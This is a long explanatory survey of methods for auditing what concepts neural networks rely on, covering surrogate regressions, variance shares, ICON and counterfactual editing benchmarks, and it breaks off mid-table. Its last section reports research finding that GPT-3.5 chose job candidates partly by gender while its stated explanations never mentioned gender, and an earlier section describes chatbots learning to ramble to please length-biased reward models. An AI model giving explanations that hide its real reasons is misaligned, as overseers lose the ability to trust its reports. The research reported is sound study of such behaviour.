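The method was then tested on simulated data with 100 concepts, where the true values were known. The correction brought the estimates closer to the truth, and made them exact in large samples when the context and the label affected the data in completely separate directions. Without it, the bias remained even with more data. The simulation drew the context independently of the label, so it couldn't show how the method performs when the two are related.

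On the bird photographs, the debiased model's five best guesses included the correct species 49.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary version. A remove-and-retrain test then set the lowest-ranked concepts to zero, retrained the second part of the model and measured the accuracy again. The debiased model kept a larger share of its initial accuracy as up to 95% of the concepts were removed.

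These results are encouraging for predicting species, but they are weaker evidence about the explanations. The new training targets depend only on the species, so learning them is close to learning to classify species, and we'd expect accuracy to improve. The ranking in step 4 also doesn't use the second part's weights, so a concept that is unusually prominent in an image ranks highly even if the model hardly uses it.

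### When the context goes with the label

Shortcuts exist because context and label are correlated, and the method assumes they are not. Suppose annotators rate a border as more irregular when there is a ruler next to it, so that the rating is B + 0.4R, where B is the true irregularity of the border and R indicates whether a ruler is present. Half the invented lesions are malignant, and B averages 0.5 for malignant lesions and −0.5 for benign ones.

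| Photographs with a ruler | Average R, malignant and benign | Average rating, malignant and benign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of malignant, 50% of benign | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 80% of malignant, 20% of benign | 0.6 and −0.6 | 0.74 and −0.74 |

In the first row, averaging removes the ruler's influence and the method works. In the second row, almost a third of the difference between the averages comes from rulers, but the method treats all of it as a difference in borders.

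Averaging within each class also discards information needed to estimate the coefficients. In the second row, the average ruler value is ±0.6 and the average true border is ±0.5, so even with perfect ratings the averaged ruler would be exactly 1.2 times the averaged border. With two diagnoses, all averaged concepts are perfectly collinear, and no regression can separate their coefficients. Predicting the averages from images doesn't help, because the best prediction is a mixture of the same two averages. With 200 bird species, at most 199 of the 312 averaged concepts can vary independently.

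The method also loses the unexpected combinations that a joint regression relies on, because it replaces each image's annotations with the average for its label. A benign lesion next to a ruler, for example, gets the average annotations for benign lesions. The direct arrow from label to image also lets unlisted features influence the image without passing through the concepts, so the label doesn't meet the third condition for an instrument. As a result, the method can attribute the contributions of unlisted features to the named concepts.

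Bahadori and Heckerman's method therefore seems reasonable for cleaning up annotations of traits that are nearly constant within a class, but it is a poor choice for finding out whether a network relies on rulers.

### Correcting machine scores with a human sample

Recent corrections for errors in machine-made annotations usually rely on a small sample that people have also annotated. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) argues that researchers who measure concepts with a language model need such a sample. In its examples from finance and politics, changing the model or the wording of the prompt changed the size, sign and statistical significance of the coefficients.

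Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a correction that takes three regressions. The analyst fits the equation to machine scores for the large dataset, then to machine scores and to human annotations for the small sample. The difference between the last two estimates the bias:

corrected coefficient = large-sample machine coefficient + (human coefficient − small-sample machine coefficient)

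With invented numbers for a version of the skin-lesion classifier that also responds to unrecorded properties, the calculation looks like this:

| | Border | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Machine scores, large dataset | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Machine scores, small sample | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Human annotations, small sample | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Corrected | 0.86 + 1.20 = 2.06 | 1.57 − 0.60 = 0.97 |

The method suits surrogate regressions because it assumes nothing about the quality of the scores, and its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if the true relation isn't linear. The inputs that humans score must be a random sample, or the analyst must know how likely each input was to be chosen. In one test, Kluger and colleagues regressed house prices on income, night-time light and road density, using satellite images to predict the last two. The uncorrected coefficient on light was consistently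 too large, while the corrected one was about right and varied less than an estimate from the 1,500 fully measured cases alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping a language model's probabilities, instead of only its most likely answer, can make such corrections more precise.

People who check a sample of a model's labels can still miss the errors that matter. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label which of 35,618 job advertisements offered remote work, then regressed pay on those labels. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more, compared with about 15% after correction. The model rarely labelled a non-remote job as remote, so it would have seemed very accurate to anyone who checked only the jobs it had labelled remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs it found. This tendency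 to miss better-paid remote jobs accounted for about two-thirds of the bias.

An auditor of the skin-lesion classifier should therefore also check photographs in which the scoring model found no ruler. Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome (here, the network's logit) from annotators. A person's decisions about which jobs were remote followed salary about three times as closely when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, although the evidence for this difference was not conclusive.

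## Dividing shared variance among correlated concepts

Even an auditor with accurate annotations has to decide how to rank the concepts. Coefficients depend on units, so many people rank concepts by how much of the output's variance each one explains. The share explained by the whole regression, R², is 1 minus the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the output. If the concepts are uncorrelated, R² is the sum of their individual shares. Correlation leaves R² well defined, but there is no longer a unique way to divide it among the concepts.

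In the invented skin-lesion classifier, the logit is exactly 2B + R, and B (irregular border) and R (ruler) have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The variance of the logit is

Var(2B + R) = 4·Var(B) + Var(R) + 4·Cov(B, R) = 4 + 1 + 2 = 7

The 4 comes from the border and the 1 from the ruler. The remaining 2 exists only because irregular borders and rulers tend to appear together, so it doesn't belong to either concept.

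A regression on the border alone explains 6.25 of the 7, and a regression on the ruler alone explains 4. Together they explain all 7, so the border adds 3 to what the ruler explains, and the ruler adds 0.75 to what the border explains. These numbers give four different sets of shares.

| Rule | Border | Ruler | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 0.89 | 0.57 | How well does this concept predict the logit if we know nothing else? |
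| Each concept entered last | 0.43 | 0.11 | How much explained variance would we lose by leaving this concept out? |
| Shapley average | 0.66 | 0.34 | How much does this concept add on average over all orders of entry? |
| Border first, then ruler | 0.89 | 0.11 | How much does the border explain, and how much does the ruler add? |

The shares in the first row add up to 1.46 because they count the overlap of 0.46 twice. Those in the second row add up to 0.54 because they leave it out. The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. According to *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026), Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had in effect proposed using it for regression by 1980. With two concepts, the Shapley value gives each half of the overlap, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*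 (2021) explains.

Another rule multiplies each standardized coefficient by the concept's correlation with the logit. This gives shares of 0.71 and 0.29, which also add up to 1. But for a network that computes 2B − 0.5R, the same rule gives 1.08 to the border and −0.08 to the ruler. Grömping (2015) rejects the rule in *Variable importance in regression models* because of such negative shares. She also compares many rules on data about fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. They all rank education first, except the rule that depends on the order of entry, but the shares vary widely. She predicts that statisticians will never agree on a single way to divide the variance among correlated variables.

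### Should an unused concept get a share?

If the network computes 2B and ignores rulers, the ruler explains 25% of the variance on its own and 0% when entered last, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, 12.5%. Grömping (2007) argues in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that whether it is a mistake to give an unused concept a nonzero share depends on the causal graph.

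If doctors add a ruler because the border looks irregular, the ruler has no influence on this network's logit and should get no share of the variance. If the second concept is instead the patient's age, and age makes borders more irregular, then age influences the logit through the border, even though its joint coefficient is zero. The regression is the same in both cases, so Grömping considers the Shapley share a sensible precaution for people who don't know the causal graph. She also describes a weighted average that always gives nothing to a concept with a coefficient of zero. For 2B + R, it gives 0.80 to B and 0.20 to R. Its estimates are usually less stable than those of the Shapley shares when the concepts are positively correlated.

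This precaution is less useful to an auditor looking for shortcuts, who wants to know whether the network responds to rulers directly. The Shapley share also depends on how many similar concepts are on the list. In an example from *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), all the variables are copies of one another, so each gets an equal part of the total. If an auditor recorded the border under ten names, each name would get a tenth of the border's share, and the network's main concept could look unimportant.

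None of these shares predicts the effect of an intervention. If the clinic banned rulers and the borders stayed the same, the variance of the logit would fall from 7 to 4, or by 43%, but the ruler's share in the first table is 57%, 34% or 11%. Grömping explains that this is because an intervention can also change the correlations.

### How ICON divides the variance

Rane and colleagues developed ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) to divide the variance of a network's hidden layers as well as its output. Their main criticism is that existing methods test each concept separately. For example, people often judge a concept's importance by how accurately a linear probe can predict it from a layer's activations. But a probe can predict rulers from the logit 2B with an R² of 0.25, even though this network ignores rulers.

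Activation vectors have a similar problem. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that vectors from accurate probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that separately trained vectors for concepts that often appear together, such as beards and moustaches, point in similar directions.

ICON considers all the concepts together:

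1. Put the concepts and the true label in one table and the layer's activations in another. Rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the first table's columns and a weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance. This is *partial least squares*. The squared weights in each sum must add up to 1, since larger weights would otherwise always increase the covariance.
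3. Subtract from each table whatever its own weighted sum predicts, then repeat step 2 on the remainders. The sums from different rounds are uncorrelated within each table, or *orthogonal*, so the variance they explain can be added up without counting anything twice. Stop when a new pair of sums adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, regress the weighted sum of activations on the concepts and the label, entering them one at a time from the largest squared weight to the smallest. Each gets the variance it adds, so the strongest one keeps everything it shares with the weaker ones.
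5. Add up each concept's variance over all the pairs and divide by the variance of the layer. The rest is the *unexplained share*.

Leaving out the label for now, step 2 gives the border a weight of 0.78 and the ruler 0.62 for the invented classifier's logit. The border enters first, so ICON attributes 0.89 of the logit's variance to the border and 0.11 to the ruler, leaving none unexplained.

The sequential rule in step 4 is controversial. Grömping's 2015 review, which Rane and colleagues cite, calls shares unacceptable if they depend on the order of entry, except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural order. Her earlier paper warns that letting the data determine the order can produce "quite arbitrary allocations". For example, an invented network that computes B + R gives the two concepts equal weight, but at a correlation of 0.5 whichever enters first gets 75% of the variance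 and the other gets 25%. Chance differences in the sample determine which enters first. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a convention, and they chose it because it reduces false positives when auditors screen a long list of concepts.

### Ninety networks with known answers

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained 90 small networks on the simulated brain images described earlier, where only 15 of the 100 candidate concepts affect the activations. The networks covered six causal graphs, five sizes and three random starting points. They gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from intervening on it.

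They compared ICON with seven other methods:

- four from statistics, which were the variance each concept explains alone, the variance it adds when entered last (often called *partial R²*), its Shapley share, and its squared standardized coefficients;
- three from concept-based explanation, which were linear probes, TCAV with the usual activation vectors, and TCAV with the pattern vectors that Pahde and colleagues recommend.

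They rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1, then measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the true shares. For example, estimating 60% and 40% when the true shares are 80% and 20% gives an error of 0.2. The table shows the median errors.

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (entered last) |
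| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (entered last) |

ICON was clearly more accurate in the hidden layers. At the logit, the ordinary method of entering each concept last was just as accurate, so an auditor who only wants to explain the prediction has little reason to use ICON. Rane and colleagues point out that part of the error of the probes and activation vectors comes from a difference in scale, because their scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

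Most of the other methods' error in the hidden layers came from the two confounders and from decoys, concepts that correlated with a real one but had no effect of their own. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to concepts with no effect grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes, 8 to 16 for the variance each concept explains alone, and at most 1.2 for ICON.

Standardized coefficients and partial R² didn't get worse as the correlation rose either, as we'd expect from methods that adjust for the other concepts. But they gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even at a correlation of zero. Much of this excess is probably sampling noise. With 30 concepts and 500 images, every irrelevant concept explains a little variance by chance, and ICON discards most of this in step 3. Partial R² needed about 5,000 images to reach ICON's accuracy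 in the last hidden layer, while ICON's error stopped falling at about 250. Needing fewer images is an advantage for ICON because annotations are expensive.

The simulation also favours ICON's rule for shared variance. The 15 concepts with real effects were independent of one another, so in every correlated pair of concepts at least one had no effect. In such pairs, giving the shared variance to the stronger concept is usually right. The simulation doesn't include cases like the invented classifier, where two correlated concepts both affect the network.

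### A weaker concept that the network does use

Suppose the correlation between borders and rulers is 0.95. The table shows the ruler's results for a classifier that computes 2B + R and for one that computes 2B.

| Logit | Ruler's joint coefficient | Alone | Entered last | Shapley | ICON's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B + R | 1 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 2B | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

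Erasing a ruler lowers the first network's logit by 2 and doesn't change the second's, yet every variance share is nearly the same for both networks. The Shapley share suggests that both rely heavily on rulers, and ICON's rule suggests that neither does. Rane and colleagues name a concept in their charts only if its share reaches 5% in at least one layer, so they wouldn't name the ruler for either network.

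The joint coefficients do distinguish the two networks. With 400 photographs and the unrecorded variation assumed earlier, the standard error at this correlation is 0.16, so an auditor could tell a coefficient of 1 from 0. A concept's variance share is small when the concept rarely varies independently of the others, even if the network responds to it strongly. The coefficient with its standard error is therefore more informative than the share for finding shortcuts in a network's output.

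### An artefact that the network had never seen

Rane and colleagues also tested ICON on real photographs of skin lesions. They made ten versions of the training data, with the outline of a microscope lens pasted into 0% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, and trained a network on each. Their analysis included nine artefacts as concepts and the nine diagnoses as labels. In an audit dataset where 10% of the melanoma photographs showed the lens, the lens accounted for about 0% of the explained variance in the output of the network trained without pasted lenses, and 43% for the network trained with the most.

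They then audited the clean network, which was trained without the lens, on datasets where the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, up to 12%, and the scores from both kinds of activation vector stayed high. In a similar test, they pasted timestamps next to the lens and audited a network that relied on the lens but was trained without timestamps. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while the usual activation vectors gave it between 0.5% and 11%.

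ICON also showed that the early layers of both the clean network and one that had learned the shortcut contained information about the lens, because the lens was in the photographs. In the later layers, only the network that used the lens still contained this information.

These results show that ICON avoids some false alarms that probes and activation vectors raise, but they are weaker evidence that it finds every shortcut. The researchers measured the lens's share in networks that had learned to use it, but only when the correlation between lens and melanoma was 0.30. At 0.94, ICON's rule can give the lens a low score even if the network responds to it, because melanoma may enter first and take nearly all the shared variance. The researchers also assumed that the clean network ignores the lens because it never saw one. That is plausible, but an unfamiliar object can still change a network's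 output.

The shares also leave out the variance that nothing on the list explained. At the output, this unexplained variance was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained with lenses in 40% of its melanoma photographs. In the hidden layers, it was about 80% or more.

### Drinking, age and brain scans

In two further studies, nobody knew the correct attributions in advance. The first network identified binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older British people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost no additional variance to drinking itself. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, along with drinking and several health-related concepts such as body mass index.

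Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on people chosen so that sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two-thirds of the first network's improvement over guessing had disappeared. This supports the conclusion that the first network mostly detected sex, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from a different network. It also isn't strong evidence against the probe, which had found sex too.

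The second network estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to true age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The linear probe gave high scores to employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure, most of which are related to age.

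The researchers took the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, eight in total, and checked them in two ways:

- They compared the network's error in two groups with the same ages, one where the concept was unrelated to age and one where it had its usual relation to age. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the first group. For the six concepts they could test, the average errors differed by less than 0.07 years, and none of the differences was statistically significant.
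- They tested whether the estimate still depended on the concept once age and the other seven concepts were known. It did for three of them, which were the scan date, reaction time and alcohol use. These were ICON's top three after age.

Neither check supported employment status, household income or sex, the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly. But the first check couldn't be run for employment status, which the probe had ranked highest, because some age groups had no retired people. The second check isn't fully independent of ICON. Both adjust for age and the other concepts, so the check was likely to agree more with ICON than with a probe, which tests one concept at a time. ICON's scores for its top three concepts were only 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001, so those dependencies are tiny even if they are real.

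### Including the true label

Rane and colleagues include the label as a proxy for real signs of disease that nobody recorded, but this can introduce a new error. Suppose a network reads a brain scan and computes 2M + S, where M is an unrecorded sign of disease and S is the patient's sex. M and S are independent, and each has variance 1. The label is the severity of the disease, Y = M + S, which is a collider because M and S both affect it.

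| Recorded variables | Fitted equation | Share of sex | Share of the label | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | S | 20% | – | 80% |
| Sex and the label | 2Y − S | 10% | 90% | 0% |

When sex is the only concept, it gets the right coefficient of 1 and the right share of 20%. Adding the label reverses the sign of its coefficient and halves its share. It also lowers the unexplained share to zero, so the list of concepts appears complete although M is still missing.

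The label isn't always a collider. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the label is a film's star rating, which influences the words of the review. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films, a network that responds only to praise would seem to respond to the genre. Including the rating in the regression would help correct this.

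In the brain-age study, the label can't be a collider because none of the concepts causes a person's age. The binge-drinking label could be one, because sex may influence drinking, and so may traits that are visible in a brain scan but missing from the concept list. In the simulation, several concepts influenced the label and ICON still did well, so the error isn't always large. Rane and colleagues don't settle when ICON's shares can be read causally, and they recommend following up its findings with targeted tests. An auditor could also run ICON with and without the label. If a concept's share changes a lot, the auditor has to choose between the two results using the causal graph.

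## Checking coefficients by changing the concept

An auditor who doubts a coefficient can change the concept in the input and run the network again. The invented skin-lesion classifier's logit is exactly 2B + R, but a regression on the ruler alone gives the ruler a coefficient of 2, because rulers tend to appear next to irregular borders. Erasing a ruler lowers R from 1 to −1, so the logit should fall by 4 if this coefficient is the ruler's effect. If the auditor erases the rulers from a few photographs and the logit falls by only 2 each time, the coefficient can't be the ruler's effect.

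### Assigning rulers at random

Auditors can assign concepts at random, just as medical trials assign treatments. Suppose four of the eight invented photographs show irregular borders, but nobody has annotated the borders. The auditor picks four photographs at random, adds a ruler to any that lack one, and removes any rulers from the other four. Suppose each group happens to contain two photographs with irregular borders and two without.

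| Ruler after the draw | Logits | Average logit |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1 |
| no | 1, 1, −3, −3 | −1 |

The averages differ by 2, or 1 per unit of R, which is the ruler's true effect. In the original photographs they differed by 4, because whatever led doctors to use a ruler was also associated with irregular borders. Now only the draw determines which photographs have a ruler, so the causal graph has no arrows into R, and no confounder can link the ruler to the logit.

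The omitted-variable formula gives the same result. When the ruler is randomly assigned, regressing any omitted concept on it gives a slope of zero, apart from chance, so leaving that concept out causes no bias. This holds even for concepts that nobody has thought of. Errors in the border annotations also stop mattering, because the auditor no longer needs to adjust for the border.

With a single concept coded 0 or 1, the least-squares line passes through the mean of each group, so its slope is the difference in means, even if the network isn't linear. In the ten photographs given earlier to the invented bed-and-lamp network, "bed" had a joint coefficient of 0.36 but a causal concept effect of 0.2. If the auditor assigns beds at random, the expected difference in means is 0.2.

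A random draw can still put more irregular borders in one group. With 400 photographs, such imbalances give the ruler's coefficient a standard error of 0.1. Running every photograph through the network both with and without a ruler avoids the imbalance, because both versions have the same border, and the difference between their outputs is always exactly 2. Drug trials can't make this comparison, because a patient can't receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

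Editing a finished photograph measures a direct effect. Even if doctors add rulers because of the border, retouching the border afterwards won't make a ruler appear.

### Images from a generative model

Erasing a ruler is easy, but many concepts are harder to edit. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues tried using a generative model, a network that produces images. Theirs takes a class, a concept value and a random code that determines everything else in the image. They used it in two ways:

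- They generated two images from the same class and code, with the concept switched on in one and off in the other.
- They converted a real image into a code, generated a new version with the concept switched, and compared it with the real image.

Checking the results required images that could be edited exactly. One set showed the coloured bars described earlier. Another showed bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in from a different photograph. The table compares the true effects on the network's output with both estimates and with the plain difference in means between unedited images.

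| How often the concept appears in each class | True effect | Two generated images | Real and generated image | Unedited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red in 60% of horizontal and 40% of vertical bars | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red in 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red in 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Object in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
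| Object in 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The difference in means is too large in every row because the concept is correlated with the class. Comparing two generated images gives almost the correct effect, while comparing a real image with a generated one often misses half of it or more. Goyal and colleagues don't explain this gap. One possible reason is that generated images differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the concept, and two generated images share those differences.

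They also tested blonde hair in celebrity portraits, where the comparison with real images did slightly better. The true effect was unknown there, so they used another generative model to calculate a reference value. They did this by comparing real images with generated ones, so the test favoured the design that makes the same comparison.

A generative model can also learn the correlations it is supposed to remove. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model trained on street scenes might add cars when asked for bicycles. In the invented example, if an editing program has learned the correlation of 0.5 between borders and rulers, adding a ruler raises R by 2 and also raises B by 1, so the logit rises by 4. That is 2 per unit of R, the same as the biased coefficient from the regression on the ruler alone, so the auditor would take the edit as confirmation of that coefficient.

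Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. Switching the class itself should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless concept, one assigned to images at random, should have none. Their model passed both checks on coloured digits. But the second check can't reveal the problem in the example, because a randomly assigned concept isn't correlated with anything the program could change by mistake.

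### Reviews that people rewrote

People can do the editing for text. To create CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, making 15,089 texts with the originals. Five other people judged each aspect of every text, and a majority saw the intended change for 99% of the edits. Five people also gave each text a star rating.

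We can use the ratings to compare an edit's effect on readers with its effect on a network. The table shows what happened when an edit changed an aspect from bad to good. The network is BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained to predict the star ratings.

| Aspect | Change in readers' stars | Change in BERT's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
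| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But BERT reacts to service about 45% more strongly than readers do, which an auditor who studied only the readers' ratings would miss.

The dataset is mainly meant to test explanation methods. Each method predicts how an edit will change the network's output, and its score is the distance between the predicted and actual changes. One method is a surrogate regression of the network's output on the four aspects. It predicts an edit's effect by subtracting the fitted output before the edit from the fitted output after it.

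The researchers also included a simple matching method as a baseline. To predict what happens if the food gets worse, it finds another review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the network's outputs for the two reviews. This baseline did best overall. Only two methods, the surrogate regression and one that erases a concept from the network's hidden states, equalled it on any of the three distance measures.

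These results count against TCAV and the other methods that did worse, but the comparison was uneven. Matching and the surrogate regression used the direction in which the aspect would change and estimates of all four aspects, while TCAV used neither. Matching also starts from the network's actual output for the original review, so it only has to estimate the output after the edit. A method can therefore predict individual changes well without having the right coefficients, as Gao and Chen's results on the same dataset showed.

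### Texts from a known causal graph

In January 2026, Toker and colleagues published a benchmark that doesn't need human editors. They wrote down a causal graph and an equation for every concept, and had GPT-4o, a language model, turn the concept values into a text of about 300 words. Their three datasets are:

- interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of violence at work;
- posts in a medical forum, from which it predicts a disease;
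- personal statements from job applicants, from which it predicts how well qualified they are.

Each text also follows a template and includes facts about an invented person, so that the texts vary. When the researchers change a concept, they keep the same template, person and random noise in the equations. They recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the text again with its own randomness switched off.

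They score explanation methods in two ways. The *error distance* is the average of the three distances from CEBaB, so 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* is how often a method correctly predicts which of two concept changes will raise a class's probability more, so 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. The table gives averages over the three datasets and five language models.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
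|---|---|---|
| Matching on the hidden states of a network trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general-purpose text embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on the hidden states of a network not trained for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| A language model edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
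| Erasing the concept from hidden states (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching again performs best, but even its best version gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It did much better at explaining a small network trained on the same task (0.16 and 0.88) than at explaining GPT-4o (0.48 and 0.70). This may be because the matching network had learned that task from similar examples, so both networks would treat the same texts as similar.

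Toker and colleagues also checked whether the methods could identify the concepts with the largest average effects. In the three cases they list, the best matching method found all of the top three concepts in one case and two of the three in the other two. For GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants, the method listed age instead of race.

Edits by a language model did badly on the new benchmark, although earlier researchers had found that such edits did better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think that tests against human edits mostly measure how well a method imitates human editing. That seems too harsh. When somebody rewrites only the remarks about the food, the change in the network's output is a real effect of the new text, though a different effect from the one in the new benchmark.

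CEBaB's editors change one concept and leave the others alone, which gives a direct effect. In Toker and colleagues' texts, the change spreads to the concepts that depend on it, which gives a total effect. If doctors add rulers because of the border, the border's joint coefficient of 2 would match the direct effect, and its single-concept slope of 2.5 would match the total effect. Each would be off by 0.5 per unit if scored against the other effect. A low score on either benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a coefficient is wrong unless the coefficient was supposed to estimate the effect that benchmark measures.

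This difference probably doesn't explain the whole failure of the language-model edits. Toker and colleagues' main prompt allowed the dependent concepts to change, but the editing model had no access to the equations or the noise, so it could only estimate how much those concepts should change.

The same texts show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that models they hadn't trained on the task, such as GPT-4o, mostly responded less to race, gender and age than the trained ones did, and suspect that safety training is the reason. In the interviews with nurses, however, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any of the other four models.

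### Rewriting an answer twice

Companies often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model scores answers higher just for being long, the chatbot will learn to ramble. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure such effects.

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gives the single-concept slope again. Long answers may also be more careful or more complete, so this slope mixes those properties with length.

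A language model can rewrite an answer to make it longer or shorter, but it also makes changes that nobody asked for. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. In one test, Reber and colleagues asked it to rewrite a film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The reward model gave the original, which was full of typos, a score of −7.6 and the rewrite a score of −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the rewrite to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, which suggests that the earlier increase came from correcting the typos rather than from removing the initial vowel.

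Their method compares the two rewrites and ignores the score of the original. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimate is

score(attribute removed, then restored) − score(attribute removed)

For an answer without the attribute, it is

score(attribute added) − score(attribute added, then removed)

The method averages these differences over all the answers. Both texts in each comparison have been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos.

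The same idea applies to the invented skin-lesion classifier. Suppose glare from the flash lowers the classifier's logit by 1, and an editing program removes glare every time it edits a photograph. The photograph below has an irregular border, and the ruler's true effect on the logit for this photograph is 2.

| Version | Ruler | Glare | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | 2 |
| Ruler erased | no | no | 1 |
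| Ruler put back | yes | no | 3 |

Comparing the original with the first edit gives an effect of 1, because removing the glare partly makes up for the missing ruler. Comparing the two edits gives 2.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit. The program that had learned the correlation between borders and rulers violates this assumption, because it makes the border less irregular when it erases a ruler and more irregular when it puts one back. Comparing the two edits would then give 4, so editing twice wouldn't help.

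The second assumption is that the side effects change the score by the same amount with and without the attribute. If typos lower a long answer's score more than a short one's, the method estimates the effect of length in tidy text, which may differ from its effect in the original answers.

To test the method, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimated penalty for starting with a vowel grew when they used the difference in averages or a single rewrite, but stayed near zero with the double rewrite. In a second test, they made longer reviews increasingly likely to be positive and estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The double rewrite's estimate again stayed near zero, but a single rewrite did nearly as well, so the second rewrite matters most when the side effects are large.

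For several leading reward models, the difference in averages gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the usual comparison. They also looked at a reward model designed to reduce this preference. Measured by the double rewrite, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

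Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is bias in the usual comparison. The double rewrite also measures the effect of length when GPT-4o adds it. An answer that GPT-4o has padded may be worse than one that is long because its writer had more to explain, and a reward model could reasonably score the two differently.

### Do models give their real reasons?

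Editing a question can show whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is true. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 about two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 answers. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gender.

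To do this systematically, they used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and then to remove or replace one at a time. The model under test answered each version 50 times. For every edit, they fitted a logistic regression:

ln(P(answer) / P(baseline answer)) = α + β·I

I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original, and one of the possible answers is the baseline. The researchers set I themselves, so nothing confounds β as long as the edit changes only the intended concept.

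Fifty answers don't determine β very precisely. Suppose a model chooses answer A over B in 25 of 50 cases before an edit and in 40 of 50 after it. The log odds rise from 0 to ln 4, so β is 1.39, but its standard error is 0.45. Collecting many more answers would be expensive, so Matton and colleagues fit all the regressions together in a *hierarchical* model. It assumes the β's for similar concepts, such as everything about a person's identity, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation estimated from the data.

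If that standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate in the invented example shrinks to about 0.76. If it is 2, which means edits to such concepts often have large effects, the estimate stays near 1.32. This works like a ridge penalty whose strength is estimated from the data separately for each category. The mean is 0 because the direction of the effect can vary. For example, gender might favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another.

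The researchers then measured each concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fitted probabilities of the answers before and after the edit. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. They correlated these effects with how often the model's explanations mentioned each concept. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model mentions concepts in proportion to their influence.

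| Model | Questions designed to reveal social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
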